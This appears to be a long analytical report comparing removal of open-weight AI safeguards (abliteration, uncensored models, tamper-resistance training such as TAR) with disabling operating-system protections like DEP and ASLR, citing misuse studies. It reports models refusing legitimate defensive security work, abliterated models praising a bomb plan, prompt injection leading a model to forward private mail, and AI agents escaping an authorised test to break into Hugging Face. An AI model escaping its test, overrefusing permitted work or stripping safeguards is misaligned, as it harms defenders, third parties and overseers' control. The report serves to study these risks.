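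Abliteration is less precise than a well-made crack, which leaves the rest of the program unchanged. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions on a task unrelated to safety. The models made 21,600 weekly predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, and the original versions never refused. Given the same evidence, the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for one model and 7.4 for the other. Abliteration also made one model slightly less confident and the other more confident. No version showed any skill at the task, so the differences reflect the models' biases more than their knowledge.

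Both abliterated versions came from the same developer, so other people's edits may have different side effects. Damage may also be greater in the largest models. Adam Hadley, director of the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that abliteration becomes harder as models grow and often makes them perform worse. Still, people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release.

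### What removal adds

The comparison with DEP is weakest on what people gain by removing the protection. If a computer's owner switches off DEP, an accounting program becomes easier to attack but gains no new abilities. If someone removes a model's refusals, the model will help with fraud or violence that it would have refused to help with before. A cracked program is a closer match, since removing a licence check also gives the user something the supplier meant to withhold.

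Removing refusals gives a model no new abilities. Hadley distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help a user gets. Removing the guardrails therefore gains a user more as models improve. Switching off DEP, by contrast, gives the owner no greater advantage on a more powerful computer.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 50 unsafe prompts on 20 models whose safeguards appeared to have been removed and on five unmodified models. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, so removing the safeguards had not obviously broken the models.

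These are averages for two groups, and most of the 20 modified models had no counterpart among the five unmodified ones. The unmodified models also varied, and one complied with 39% of the prompts. Still, the difference is large enough that it is hard to attribute mainly to the choice of models.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a larger test focused on terrorism. It covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and used almost 2,500 prompts. Two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find.

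Many unmodified models therefore had weak default safeguards. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when only the stated purpose of a request changed, from causing harm to doing research. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the results. Removing safeguards makes the most difference in a model that refused reliably to begin with.

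Hadley's team tested the objection that removing refusals adds little because the same information is already on the internet. They compared the models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information. The objection still holds for many individual answers, since only about a third of all responses gave useful help. Hadley adds that a model can also encourage someone and correct their mistakes over a long conversation. The benchmark did not measure this because it used single questions with no follow-up. It was also limited to English and covered 26 of about 150 types of misuse.

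### How common removal is

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found its models by searching Hugging Face for labels such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025, the search matched 8,608 repositories (the pages from which people download models), with about 43 million recorded downloads in total. These made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models then on Hugging Face. Their combined downloads were only slightly higher than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

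The figure of 8,608 is a rough guide to the number of models with safeguards removed. The search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models made for interactive fiction. Several of the busiest accounts seem to specialise in converting models to other file formats, so the same modified model may appear more than once. But the search would have missed any modified model its maker had not labelled.

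WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Software that automates abliteration has made it much more accessible. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, said that it once required a senior data scientist and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it.

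Counts of repositories and downloads do not measure how many people use these models. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a new machine for each session may download the same model many times. One person may also download a model once and then share the file with many others or run the model for them. Such hosting seemed rare in October 2025, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that gives access to hosted models.

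How people use the models is even harder to find out, because developers cannot see it. WYSU describes uses ranging from pornography and suspected terrorist research to legitimate cybersecurity work. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, but does not say how many involved models with their safeguards removed. The evidence is clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

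The small share of modified models on Hugging Face is consistent with the third premise, that most people who can remove safeguards have no reason to. It cannot confirm that premise, because everyone who wants a modified model can use the same one.

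## Whom a safeguard protects and who gains by removing it

The third premise of the analogy is that most people able to remove a safeguard have no reason to. This is true of DEP and ASLR, since the owner who could switch them off is the person they protect. Some AI safeguards also protect whoever runs the model. Others protect people who may never use it, and those safeguards matter only when someone wants to do harm. If that person removes the safeguard, the number of other users who kept it makes no difference.

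### Why owners switch off operating-system protections

An owner who turns off DEP or ASLR usually wants an old program to work, but can easily make things worse. Lawrence warns in text/plain that Windows has no good way to reset these settings after a mistake. The scripts people use to wipe them can also delete protections that a program's developer turned on.

Speed is the other common motive, and the best examples involve newer protections that slow a computer down more. One of these, Memory Integrity, uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep malicious code out of the core of Windows. WinBuzzer's *Windows 11 Gaming Can Be Improved by Disabling Certain Security Features* (2022) reports that Microsoft confirmed Memory Integrity and a related feature could slow down games. TechRadar's *Are you a gamer running Windows 11?* quotes Microsoft's advice that gamers could turn both off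 while playing and back on afterwards, along with a warning that the device might be vulnerable in the meantime. A gamer who turns them off gets the extra speed and takes most of the risk.

Linux users face a similar choice over Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that researchers published in 2018. Modern processors save time by starting work that a program may not need, and the flaws let an attacker exploit this to read secret data. The fixes slow processors down. Larabel (2021) notes in *Is It Worthwhile Running Intel Alder Lake With mitigations=off?* that some Linux users have therefore turned them off, particularly on older Intel processors without hardware fixes.

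Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* encourages administrators to work out which kinds of attack matter on their computer and disable protections against the rest "to recoup system performance". The protections stay at least partly on by default. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, went further and changed the default. According to Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), it dropped some Spectre protections from software that runs calculations on graphics chips, for a 20% gain in speed. Intel and Ubuntu's developers had agreed that the Linux kernel already dealt with the problem.

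Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision because these attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have easier options. One reader replied that nobody knows whether the next attack of this kind will be as hard. Another kept the protections on a laptop used for browsing but turned them off on offline machines that run AI models, which gained up to 30% in speed. These owners were weighing their own benefit against their own risk. They have even less reason to turn off DEP, since the non-executable stack had no measurable overhead in Yu and colleagues' tests.

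The owner's interests can still differ from other people's. Attackers can use a hijacked device against someone else, and its owner may never notice. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that a person building tools to flood websites with traffic already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. On a rented server, some of the Linux protections stop one customer's software from reading another customer's data. A hosting company that disabled them would gain speed but put its customers' data at risk. These cases differ from removing a model's refusals in order to attack someone, mainly because neither the televisions' owners nor the hosting company wants an attack to succeed.

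### Sorting AI safeguards by whom they protect

The table sorts some common AI safeguards in the same way.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Who might want it gone |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hijacking by hostile text | The user and the deployer | Outsiders, who usually cannot change the model |
| Protection of private data | The deployer and its customers | Outsiders seeking the data |
| Care with suicidal users | The user | Sometimes the same user |
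| Refusals on weapons and cyberattacks | Potential victims | Attackers, and researchers whose work the refusals block |
| Refusals on abuse imagery | The people depicted | People who want the images |

The safeguard most like DEP is resistance to hijacking. A model that reads email or web pages may follow instructions planted there by an attacker, for example by forwarding private messages. Educated Guesswork (2026) argues that any input from a third party makes a model's behaviour untrustworthy, and that current best practice is to assume it will misbehave and limit the damage. A company that runs an email assistant would like this protection to be much better and has no motive to remove it, so a good default would probably spread as DEP did. The same goes for a shop whose chatbot refuses to give one customer's address to another.

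Refusals to produce sexual images of real people protect the people depicted rather than the user. If a user removes this safeguard, the people depicted cannot restore it, because they do not control the user's copy of the model. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan community that makes such images with AI. Members share techniques and ready-made models, which reduce the skill and money that others need. Of the sexual-image models they shared, 98.7% were on a single public platform that archives models removed from other sites.

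### Three cases that are hard to sort

A suicidal user may want a model to stop suggesting a helpline and answer the question. The safeguard protects that user, as DEP protects a computer's owner, but in a crisis the user may try to remove it. The third premise therefore depends on whether the person who can remove a safeguard wants it to work at the time.

The default may still help here because removing it takes time. Someone in crisis would have to find another model, download it and get it running, and the crisis might pass before then. A ready-made model without refusals shortens that delay. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US research centre on terrorism, told the US broadcaster NPR that the way these models encourage users worries him more than the information they provide. He described the "bubbly persona" of some abliterated models, which praised a plan to build a bomb, and imagined its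 effect on someone with no other social contact. Keeping the default doesn't guarantee safety, since some parents have accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

A firm that offers a model to its customers decides for all of them whether to keep its safeguards, because customers who never receive the weights cannot edit them. Most firms have good commercial reasons to keep the refusals, but some sell access to models without them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker of such models, reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests, and sells access to it. Other people have since published 73 repackaged versions of the model.

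The third case is a security researcher whose legitimate work looks like an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 defensive requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading logs.

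The models seemed more likely to refuse requests that resembled attacks. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who explained that they were on the defending team more often (21.8%) than students who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed the explanation from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such explanations with attackers, who often give false ones. They add that a person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated defender may fail.

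The problem continued after the 2024 models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house.

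Neither example required anyone to remove a safeguard. Hugging Face described GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and did not mention modifying it. In the competition, the open-weight model, Llama 3.3, refused 6.6% of requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%. A researcher who meets needless refusals can often switch models instead of removing a model's safeguards. If every available model refuses, the researcher has the same reason as an attacker to remove refusals, though for the opposite purpose.

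### How 99% coverage can stop nobody

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whom a safeguard protects. Suppose a million people use an open-weight model and 1% of them, or 10,000, remove a safeguard. If the safeguard protects users from hijacking, the other 990,000 are still protected, which is an excellent result for a default that anyone can change.

Suppose the safeguard exists to stop 100 would-be attackers among the million users. If all 100 are among the 10,000 who remove it, it stops none of them. Its coverage is still 99%, but it covers only people who would not have attacked anyone.

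That is the worst case, because some attackers will give up when the model first refuses, and some of those who persist will fail to remove the safeguard. If *g* is the share who give up and *s* is the share of the remaining attackers who obtain a model without the safeguard, the number stopped out of every 100 attackers is 100 × [1 − (1 − *g*) × *s*]. The table assumes that only 20% of persistent attackers can remove the safeguard themselves, but that all of them can download a copy from which someone else has removed it.

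| Attackers who give up at the first refusal | Stopped if the rest must remove the safeguard themselves | Stopped if the rest can download a stripped copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 |
| 50% | 90 | 50 |
| 80% | 96 | 80 |

A stripped copy multiplies the number of successful attackers by five in every row. In the last row, the number rises from 4 to 20. The safeguard still helps there, but only against people who are easily discouraged.

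The copy may also reduce the number of attackers the safeguard discourages, because someone who has heard of the copy can download it first and never see a refusal. If half of the 80 attackers who would have given up do this, the safeguard stops 40 instead of 80. None of these changes would be visible in the coverage figure, because the 100 attackers make up only 0.01% of users.

Counting all attackers equally may make a safeguard against misuse look more effective than it is, because those who persist may also be the most capable, and for some weapons a single success would be a disaster. But an impulsive person can do serious harm with little skill, so stopping people who give up easily is still useful. If the safeguard protects against hijacking, copies without it matter little, since few people would choose a model that is easier to hijack.

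### How many people give up

The example depends heavily on the share of people who give up, and direct measurements for AI models are scarce. A study of a different online warning gives a rough idea. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined a message that Pornhub showed UK visitors whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In one year of data, 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of these triggered only one. In 5,637 sessions, people kept searching despite repeated warnings.

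The share of all searches that triggered a warning also fell, from about 0.10% in July 2021 to 0.08% a year later, after the site added a chatbot that directed people to a confidential helpline. In July 2023, while the chatbot was temporarily off, the share was about 0.09%. These figures are consistent with the chatbot having some effect, although the wording of the warning had also changed.

Using the 82% figure directly in the example would be a mistake. Scanlan and colleagues counted sessions, and one person can have many. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, so a person who saw a warning may not have wanted illegal material. The researchers also could not tell whether people went to other websites or the dark web. Someone who gives up on one site and finds the material on another is like an attacker who gives up on the original model and downloads the stripped copy.

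Interviews with offenders are more discouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen an online warning, and those who had said they closed the page or ignored it and carried on. The participants had offended and been caught, so the sample excluded anyone a warning had stopped. Scanlan and colleagues' figures probably overstate how many people give up, and these interviews understate it.

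Cisco Talos examined logs that malicious users of AI coding tools left behind. Most of these users got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. When one model refused, its user switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. In another case, the model began to resist only after it had built the basic attack tool. The logs show that such switching happens in practice, but probably overrepresent persistent users, because someone who stops after one refusal leaves little for researchers to find. WYSU reports that when a user of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, another recommended software that automates abliteration.

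There is also some evidence that convenience affects what people do with a model. 10a Labs found that new GitHub projects using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before new software made uncensored models much more plentiful, and coincided with improvements to a service that makes them easy to install. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a similar pattern in image generation. The early Stable Diffusion models, whose developer had not filtered sexual images out of the training data, became the main models used to make intimate images of people without their consent.

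Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that many people take the easiest route. A default can therefore deter some misuse as long as the alternatives are inconvenient. They are hard to keep inconvenient once someone publishes a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, often in formats that run on ordinary computers. One of the busiest accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of the models it distributed still circulate.

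### The case for removing refusals

Many people who remove refusals have no wish to hurt anyone. A model that refuses to discuss an attack is of little use for studying or simulating one. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter, despite his concerns, said police might use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

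10a Labs tried to infer motives from 1,643 public GitHub projects that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% were ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of all the projects, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools each made up 16%.

These figures are rough at best. An AI model sorted the projects, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The projects were also public, and a careful criminal would avoid working in public. The number of projects is also a poor measure of how many people use them. Still, the results make it hard to argue that either malice or legitimate research accounts for nearly all removal.

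Excessive refusals can burden defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a model without refusals, while a defender in a large organisation may have to use an approved one. In the worst case of the worked example, the refusals stop none of the 100 attackers and still hinder honest security staff, so removing them would be an improvement.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, used the Hugging Face incident to criticize refusals that go too far. He compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on how people use it than on how its maker built it. He would rather emphasize responsible use than trying to make models safe. But he accepts that models should refuse to give detailed directions for self-harm or violence, or to help with clearly criminal acts. Hugging Face said that its experience was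 not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The same incident shows that relaxing safeguards for a legitimate reason can still put others at risk. According to Cisco Talos, the attacking models were taking part in an authorised test with their safeguards deliberately relaxed. They escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Ng writes that the test was OpenAI's and that the attack was an accident.

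Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that automates abliteration, has a more basic objection. He told NPR that an AI model is a system that processes and retrieves information, like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. It troubles him that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he argues, this will "lock in power structures forever". He is working to keep his software available even if websites remove abliterated models.

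This objection concerns who decides what a model refuses, so it would still apply if refusals never blocked an honest request. It has some basis in fact. OpenAI could test models with relaxed safeguards, while Hugging Face's security staff, as customers of commercial services, could not get past the refusals. Companies make these decisions for people all over the world, most of whom have no say in them.

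People who study misuse dispute the comparison with a search engine. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models often gave an attacker more help than a web search would. Hunter is also concerned that a model may encourage a lonely user who plans to build a bomb, which a search engine does not do. Both objections apply to Ng's hammer analogy as well.

Weidmann's argument about power is harder to answer, but abliteration solves only part of the problem he describes. It transfers the decision about what a model refuses from a few companies to each person who downloads the model. Users gain freedom, but the people the refusals protect have no more say than before. Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake has no influence over either the company's rules or the choices of a stranger using a model without refusals.

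Legitimate and malicious users also depend on the same supply of models with safeguards removed. The largest distributor that 10a Labs identified takes public requests for models to convert, and a copy made for a researcher works equally well for a fraudster. Developers could reduce demand from legitimate users by making refusals more accurate, much as Microsoft gave owners less reason to turn off DEP by making it work with older programs. This would help researchers, but persistent attackers could still use any good copy that remained in circulation.

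## What tamper resistance means, compared with what ASLR does

The fourth premise of the analogy is that tamper resistance can deal with attackers who persist after a refusal. That depends on how much work they must do to overcome it, so researchers need a measurable definition of tamper resistance.

### The cheapest attack that leaves a useful model

Training changes a model's weights in small steps called updates. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance by counting them. They fix an attack, meaning one particular way of retraining the model, and a level of performance on the harmful task that counts as success. They then count the updates until the attack reaches that level. For a family of attacks, the resistance is the lowest count that any member achieves:

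*R* = the minimum of *t*(*A*) over every attack *A* in the family

Here *t*(*A*) is the number of updates attack *A* needs to restore the harmful behaviour while the model loses no more than a stated amount of general usefulness. If an attack never succeeds, its *t* is infinite. Researchers can also measure the money or computing time an attack takes. This may give a different impression, since Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of updates may take only minutes.

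Suppose three attacks on a model need 40, 900 and 5,000 updates. The model's resistance is 40, the lowest of the three. A tester who knows only the two slower attacks will report 900. But if the 40-update attack damages the model so badly that its output is incoherent, that attack does not count, and 900 is correct. Adding to the set of attacks considered, or tolerating more damage to the model, can lower the figure but never raise it. A claim that a model resists 900 updates therefore cannot be interpreted unless the tester specifies both the set of attacks and the limit on damage.

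In the standard tests in *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10%. When they relaxed the limit to 20%, the attacks produced more harmful models. When they removed it, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The limit matters because that model's answers to dangerous requests were rated very harmful, even though it may have lost too much knowledge to help anyone.

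The choice of attacks matters just as much. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps. It excludes anyone willing to spend a large part of what the original training cost, because that person could train a model without safeguards instead. That limit is reasonable, but fine-tuning is only one form of tampering. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to include editing the weights, deleting some of them and merging the model with another.

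Even within fine-tuning, testing against a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against a short attack that used few harmful examples, and the defence cut the model's harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full-strength version of the attack still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82.

A family of attacks should also include preparation that takes little computation. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but some sets are faster to retrain. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. After 293 updates on hazardous questions, the model answered 58.5% of them correctly. When the researchers first converted the weights to an equivalent form, which required no extra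 training, it reached 69.3%, about the same as an unfiltered model (68.9%). On questions outside the training set, the converted model answered 54.0% correctly and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so filtering still had some benefit. But a tester who left out the conversion would have overestimated the model's resistance to this attack.

### Accidents and attackers

Resistance to a few hundred updates might be enough in one situation and useless in another. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call these the safety regime and the security regime in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, but it can be weakened by accident, as when a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical questions and some of its refusals disappear. In the security regime, attackers with varying amounts of skill and money are trying to remove the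 safeguard.

A defence can help after harmless fine-tuning but fail against malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested one that reduced a model's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without the defence.

Rosati and Zeng's team prove a more general limit for a broad class of defences that work by slowing down retraining. An attacker who understands such a defence can restore the original retraining speed by enlarging the model, and the cost rises in proportion to how much it is enlarged. The team still recommends these defences against accidents, but expects even a large training bill to deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a government developing weapons.

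DEP and ASLR belong to the security regime when classified by what they protect against. The Linux project PaX designed its early version of ASLR to make a class of attacks fail with a "quantifiable probability", and Miller described both protections as ways to raise attackers' costs.

The people who left DEP and ASLR off were mostly careless developers, or owners who wanted an old program to work. Attackers had to get around the protections from outside, and according to Microsoft, ASLR hides the memory layout only from an attacker who lacks local access to the machine. Defaults and enforcement therefore had to overcome carelessness and inconvenience. With an open-weight model, the attacker can also be the person who removes the safeguards, and that person has full local access. The success of defaults for DEP and ASLR is therefore good evidence about accidental loss of AI safeguards, but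 much weaker evidence about deliberate removal.

### How many guesses ASLR costs

ASLR does not make an attack impossible either. If it chooses an address using *n* random bits, there are 2ⁿ possibilities. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) calculated how many guesses an attacker needs to find the right one. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try each address in turn and needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses on average. If the program picks a new layout after every guess, the attacker can never rule an address out and needs 2ⁿ guesses on average, so re-randomizing adds only as much protection as one more random bit.

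The last column of the table uses the rate of 300 guesses a second that *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) assumes.

| Random bits | Average guesses, fixed layout | Average guesses, new layout each time | Average time, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | Under 2 minutes |
| 19 | 262,144 | 524,288 | About 15 minutes |
| 28 | 134,217,728 | 268,435,456 | About 5 days |

Shacham and colleagues tried this on a web server protected by ASLR with 16 random bits. Their attack took 216 seconds on average over ten trials, ranging from 29 to 810. They concluded that this kind of ASLR did little for 32-bit computers beyond slightly slowing the spread of worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine).

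They expected 64-bit computers to offer at least 40 random bits, enough to make guessing impractical. *The Illusion of Randomness* measured about 28.8 bits for program code on Linux. Guessing is therefore more than 2,000 times easier than they expected, though still slow.

Each extra bit of randomness in ASLR doubles the attacker's work and adds little to the defender's, which is a great advantage. Slowing down retraining, the defence that Rosati and Zeng's team studied, scales much less favourably. When they made the defence 10,000 times stronger in a test that protected a single layer of a model, the number of layers the attacker had to add to overcome it rose only from one to three.

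### Failed attempts in public and in private

The designers of PaX considered it a benefit that a wrong guess usually crashes the program, because the operating system can detect a crash. They advised combining ASLR with a mechanism that reacts to crashes. As a simple example, Windows services and Internet Explorer generally stopped restarting automatically after a certain number of crashes, according to Microsoft. If an attacker facing 16 random bits gets only ten guesses, the chance of success is 10 in 65,536, or about 0.015%.

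Shacham and colleagues doubted that such mechanisms would work well on public servers. If the server shuts down after a few crashes, anyone can take it offline by crashing it on purpose, and they cited reports from 2000 that Amazon lost about $180,000 per hour offline. If the server tolerates up to nine crashes a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute. Finding one address among 2¹⁶ then takes two and a half days on average, but finding one among 2²⁸ takes about 28 years, so even a lenient limit is valuable when there are enough random bits.

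Nobody can impose such a limit on someone tampering with a downloaded model. A failed attempt damages only a working copy, and the attacker can start again from the original file without anyone noticing. Hossain and colleagues accounted for this in their tests by trying 40 combinations of settings for most attacks and keeping the one that did the most harm without exceeding the allowed loss of usefulness.

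If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% in three attempts and 87% in 40. PaX used the same formula for repeated guesses at a changing memory layout. A defender using ASLR can keep the number of attempts small, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, and so has to make each attempt either very unlikely to succeed or very expensive.

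Private attempts might be less useful if attackers couldn't easily tell when they had succeeded. With ASLR, an attacker who guesses an address correctly can tell at once, because the program behaves differently. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes models trained to give flawed answers once someone has removed their refusals, so that a successful attack is hard to recognise. Across eight models, graders judged between 51% and 90% of the answers to hazardous requests to be fatally flawed.

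Unlimited attempts still help the attacker somewhat. By comparing 64 answers to each request, the researchers recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests to one model, and for a considerably higher share with some other models. They also assumed that the attacker had no reliable source to check the answers against. An expert, or someone with access to one, would be harder to fool.

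### One success and many users

ASLR gives different computers different memory layouts, so knowing one computer's layout is little help with the next. An attacker can reuse the same malicious program, but it has to find the addresses again on each computer. Guessing 16 random bits on each of 10,000 computers takes about 328 million guesses on average. ASLR separates programs on the same computer less well, because Windows and macOS choose some addresses only at startup. Someone already running a program there can use what it reveals about those addresses to attack another program until the next restart.

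A model with its safeguards removed works for everyone who downloads it. If removal costs $10,000 and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is $1 per person. A defence that makes removal ten times as expensive raises that to only $10 per person.

Tamper resistance therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to share a modified model, or hold out until that person gives up, whereas ASLR can do a great deal of good by making each attack take more effort than a typical attacker will put in. For this reason, Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess the whole range of modified versions that might follow a release, not only the model they publish.

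Tamper resistance is more useful when the first person to succeed has a reason to keep the copy private, as a criminal group or a government might. Each such group then has to remove the safeguards itself, just as each attack on ASLR requires its own guesses. Tamper resistance could also lengthen the time between a model's release and the first stripped copy. But neither benefit protects against attackers who are willing to wait for a public copy.

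### Repairs after release

An operating system's maker can respond when attackers find a way around its protections. By 2010, some attackers had learned to bypass DEP and ASLR through optional browser plug-ins that compile scripts into machine code. They made the compiler produce code that served the attack. Internet Explorer also had a script compiler, and Microsoft added countermeasures to the browser's next version while it was still in testing. Users had to install that version to benefit.

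Updates can also weaken ASLR. *The Illusion of Randomness* found that a Linux kernel change intended to improve performance cut the randomness of large libraries' addresses from about 28.8 bits to 19, making them roughly 900 times easier to guess. A later update can reverse a mistake like this.

The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable way to strengthen copies that people have already downloaded. Tamper resistance is defined as a minimum over known attacks, so it can fall but not rise as researchers and attackers discover new methods that work on the same weights. A figure measured on release day is therefore an upper limit on the safeguard's later tamper resistance. The developer can publish a better-protected successor, and honest users may well switch to it, but an attacker can keep the old model for as long as it remains useful.

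### If every copy were different

Much of ASLR's strength comes from variety, so a developer might similarly give each person who downloads a model a slightly different copy. The equivalent sets of weights that Rosati and Carbo's team studied show that this is possible in principle, since the developer could rearrange the weights in each copy without changing any of the model's answers.

Variety among copies would not make failed attempts more visible. Each attacker would still have a complete copy and could make as many private attempts as their resources allowed. They could also download several copies and work on the easiest, whereas an attacker facing ASLR usually has to deal with whatever layout the victim's computer has. Conversion took few resources in those experiments, which suggests that an attacker might even turn a difficult copy into an easy one.

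Variety also wouldn't let the developer repair a copy after release, but it might make copies traceable. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's weights or behaviour, that can identify a single copy. If a stripped model appeared online, the developer could in theory work out who had downloaded the original, but only if the developer had checked each downloader's identity and the watermark had survived the tampering. This would restore some of the risk of discovery that attackers face with ASLR, though only after the damage was done. Surveys they cite report that it is still difficult to make watermarks both robust and hard to notice.

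An attacker who wants to break into a particular computer must defeat the ASLR on that computer, but someone who wants a model without refusals can use any copy that works. Rearranging the weights differently in each copy seems most promising against the reuse of removal methods, since a method fitted to one copy might fail on another. That would hinder people who want to strip their own copies, but everyone else could download a copy that someone had already stripped. Rearranging the weights does not stop a stripped copy from running on other people's machines, and the difference from ASLR would disappear only if something did.

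## Training safeguards to survive changes to the weights

The most direct way to make a safeguard tamper-resistant is to attack a copy of the model repeatedly before release, adjusting the original each time so that the next attack achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced one such method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in 2024. If such training could stop attackers who persist after a refusal, it would provide most of the support needed for the fourth premise.

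### How TAR works

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals or training that scrambles its knowledge of a hazardous subject. The developer then runs one training loop inside another:

1. In the inner loop, copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful material for 64 updates, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how much hazardous behaviour the copy shows.
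3. In the outer loop, work out which change to the weights would make the attacked copy safer, and apply that change to the original. At the same time, correct any loss of general ability.
4. Discard the copy and start again from the adjusted original.

In the experiments on hazardous knowledge, the outer loop ran 750 times. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that make this total as small as possible:

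*a* × average of *T*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *U*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. *T* penalises hazardous behaviour that the attack brings back. *U* penalises lost usefulness, and rises if the model predicts ordinary text less well or if its internal signals drift from what they were before this training. *a* and *b* set the balance between the two penalties. Without *U*, the developer could get a perfect result by overwriting the model with noise, which would make it useless to legitimate users as well as attackers.

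The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. Training TAR to maximize the attacker's prediction errors on hazardous text taught the model to produce enormous errors for the first few updates of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. A *T* that measures how certain the attacked model is about the next word worked better. It is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training on it eventually blocked the simulated attacks for their full length. For refusals, *T* measures whether the attacked model still favors refusing over giving a harmful answer.

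Step 3 uses an approximation. TAR treats the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight, so a change that helps the attacked copy should also help when the developer applies it to the original. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects the outcome of all 64 updates, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

### From 5,000 updates to 500

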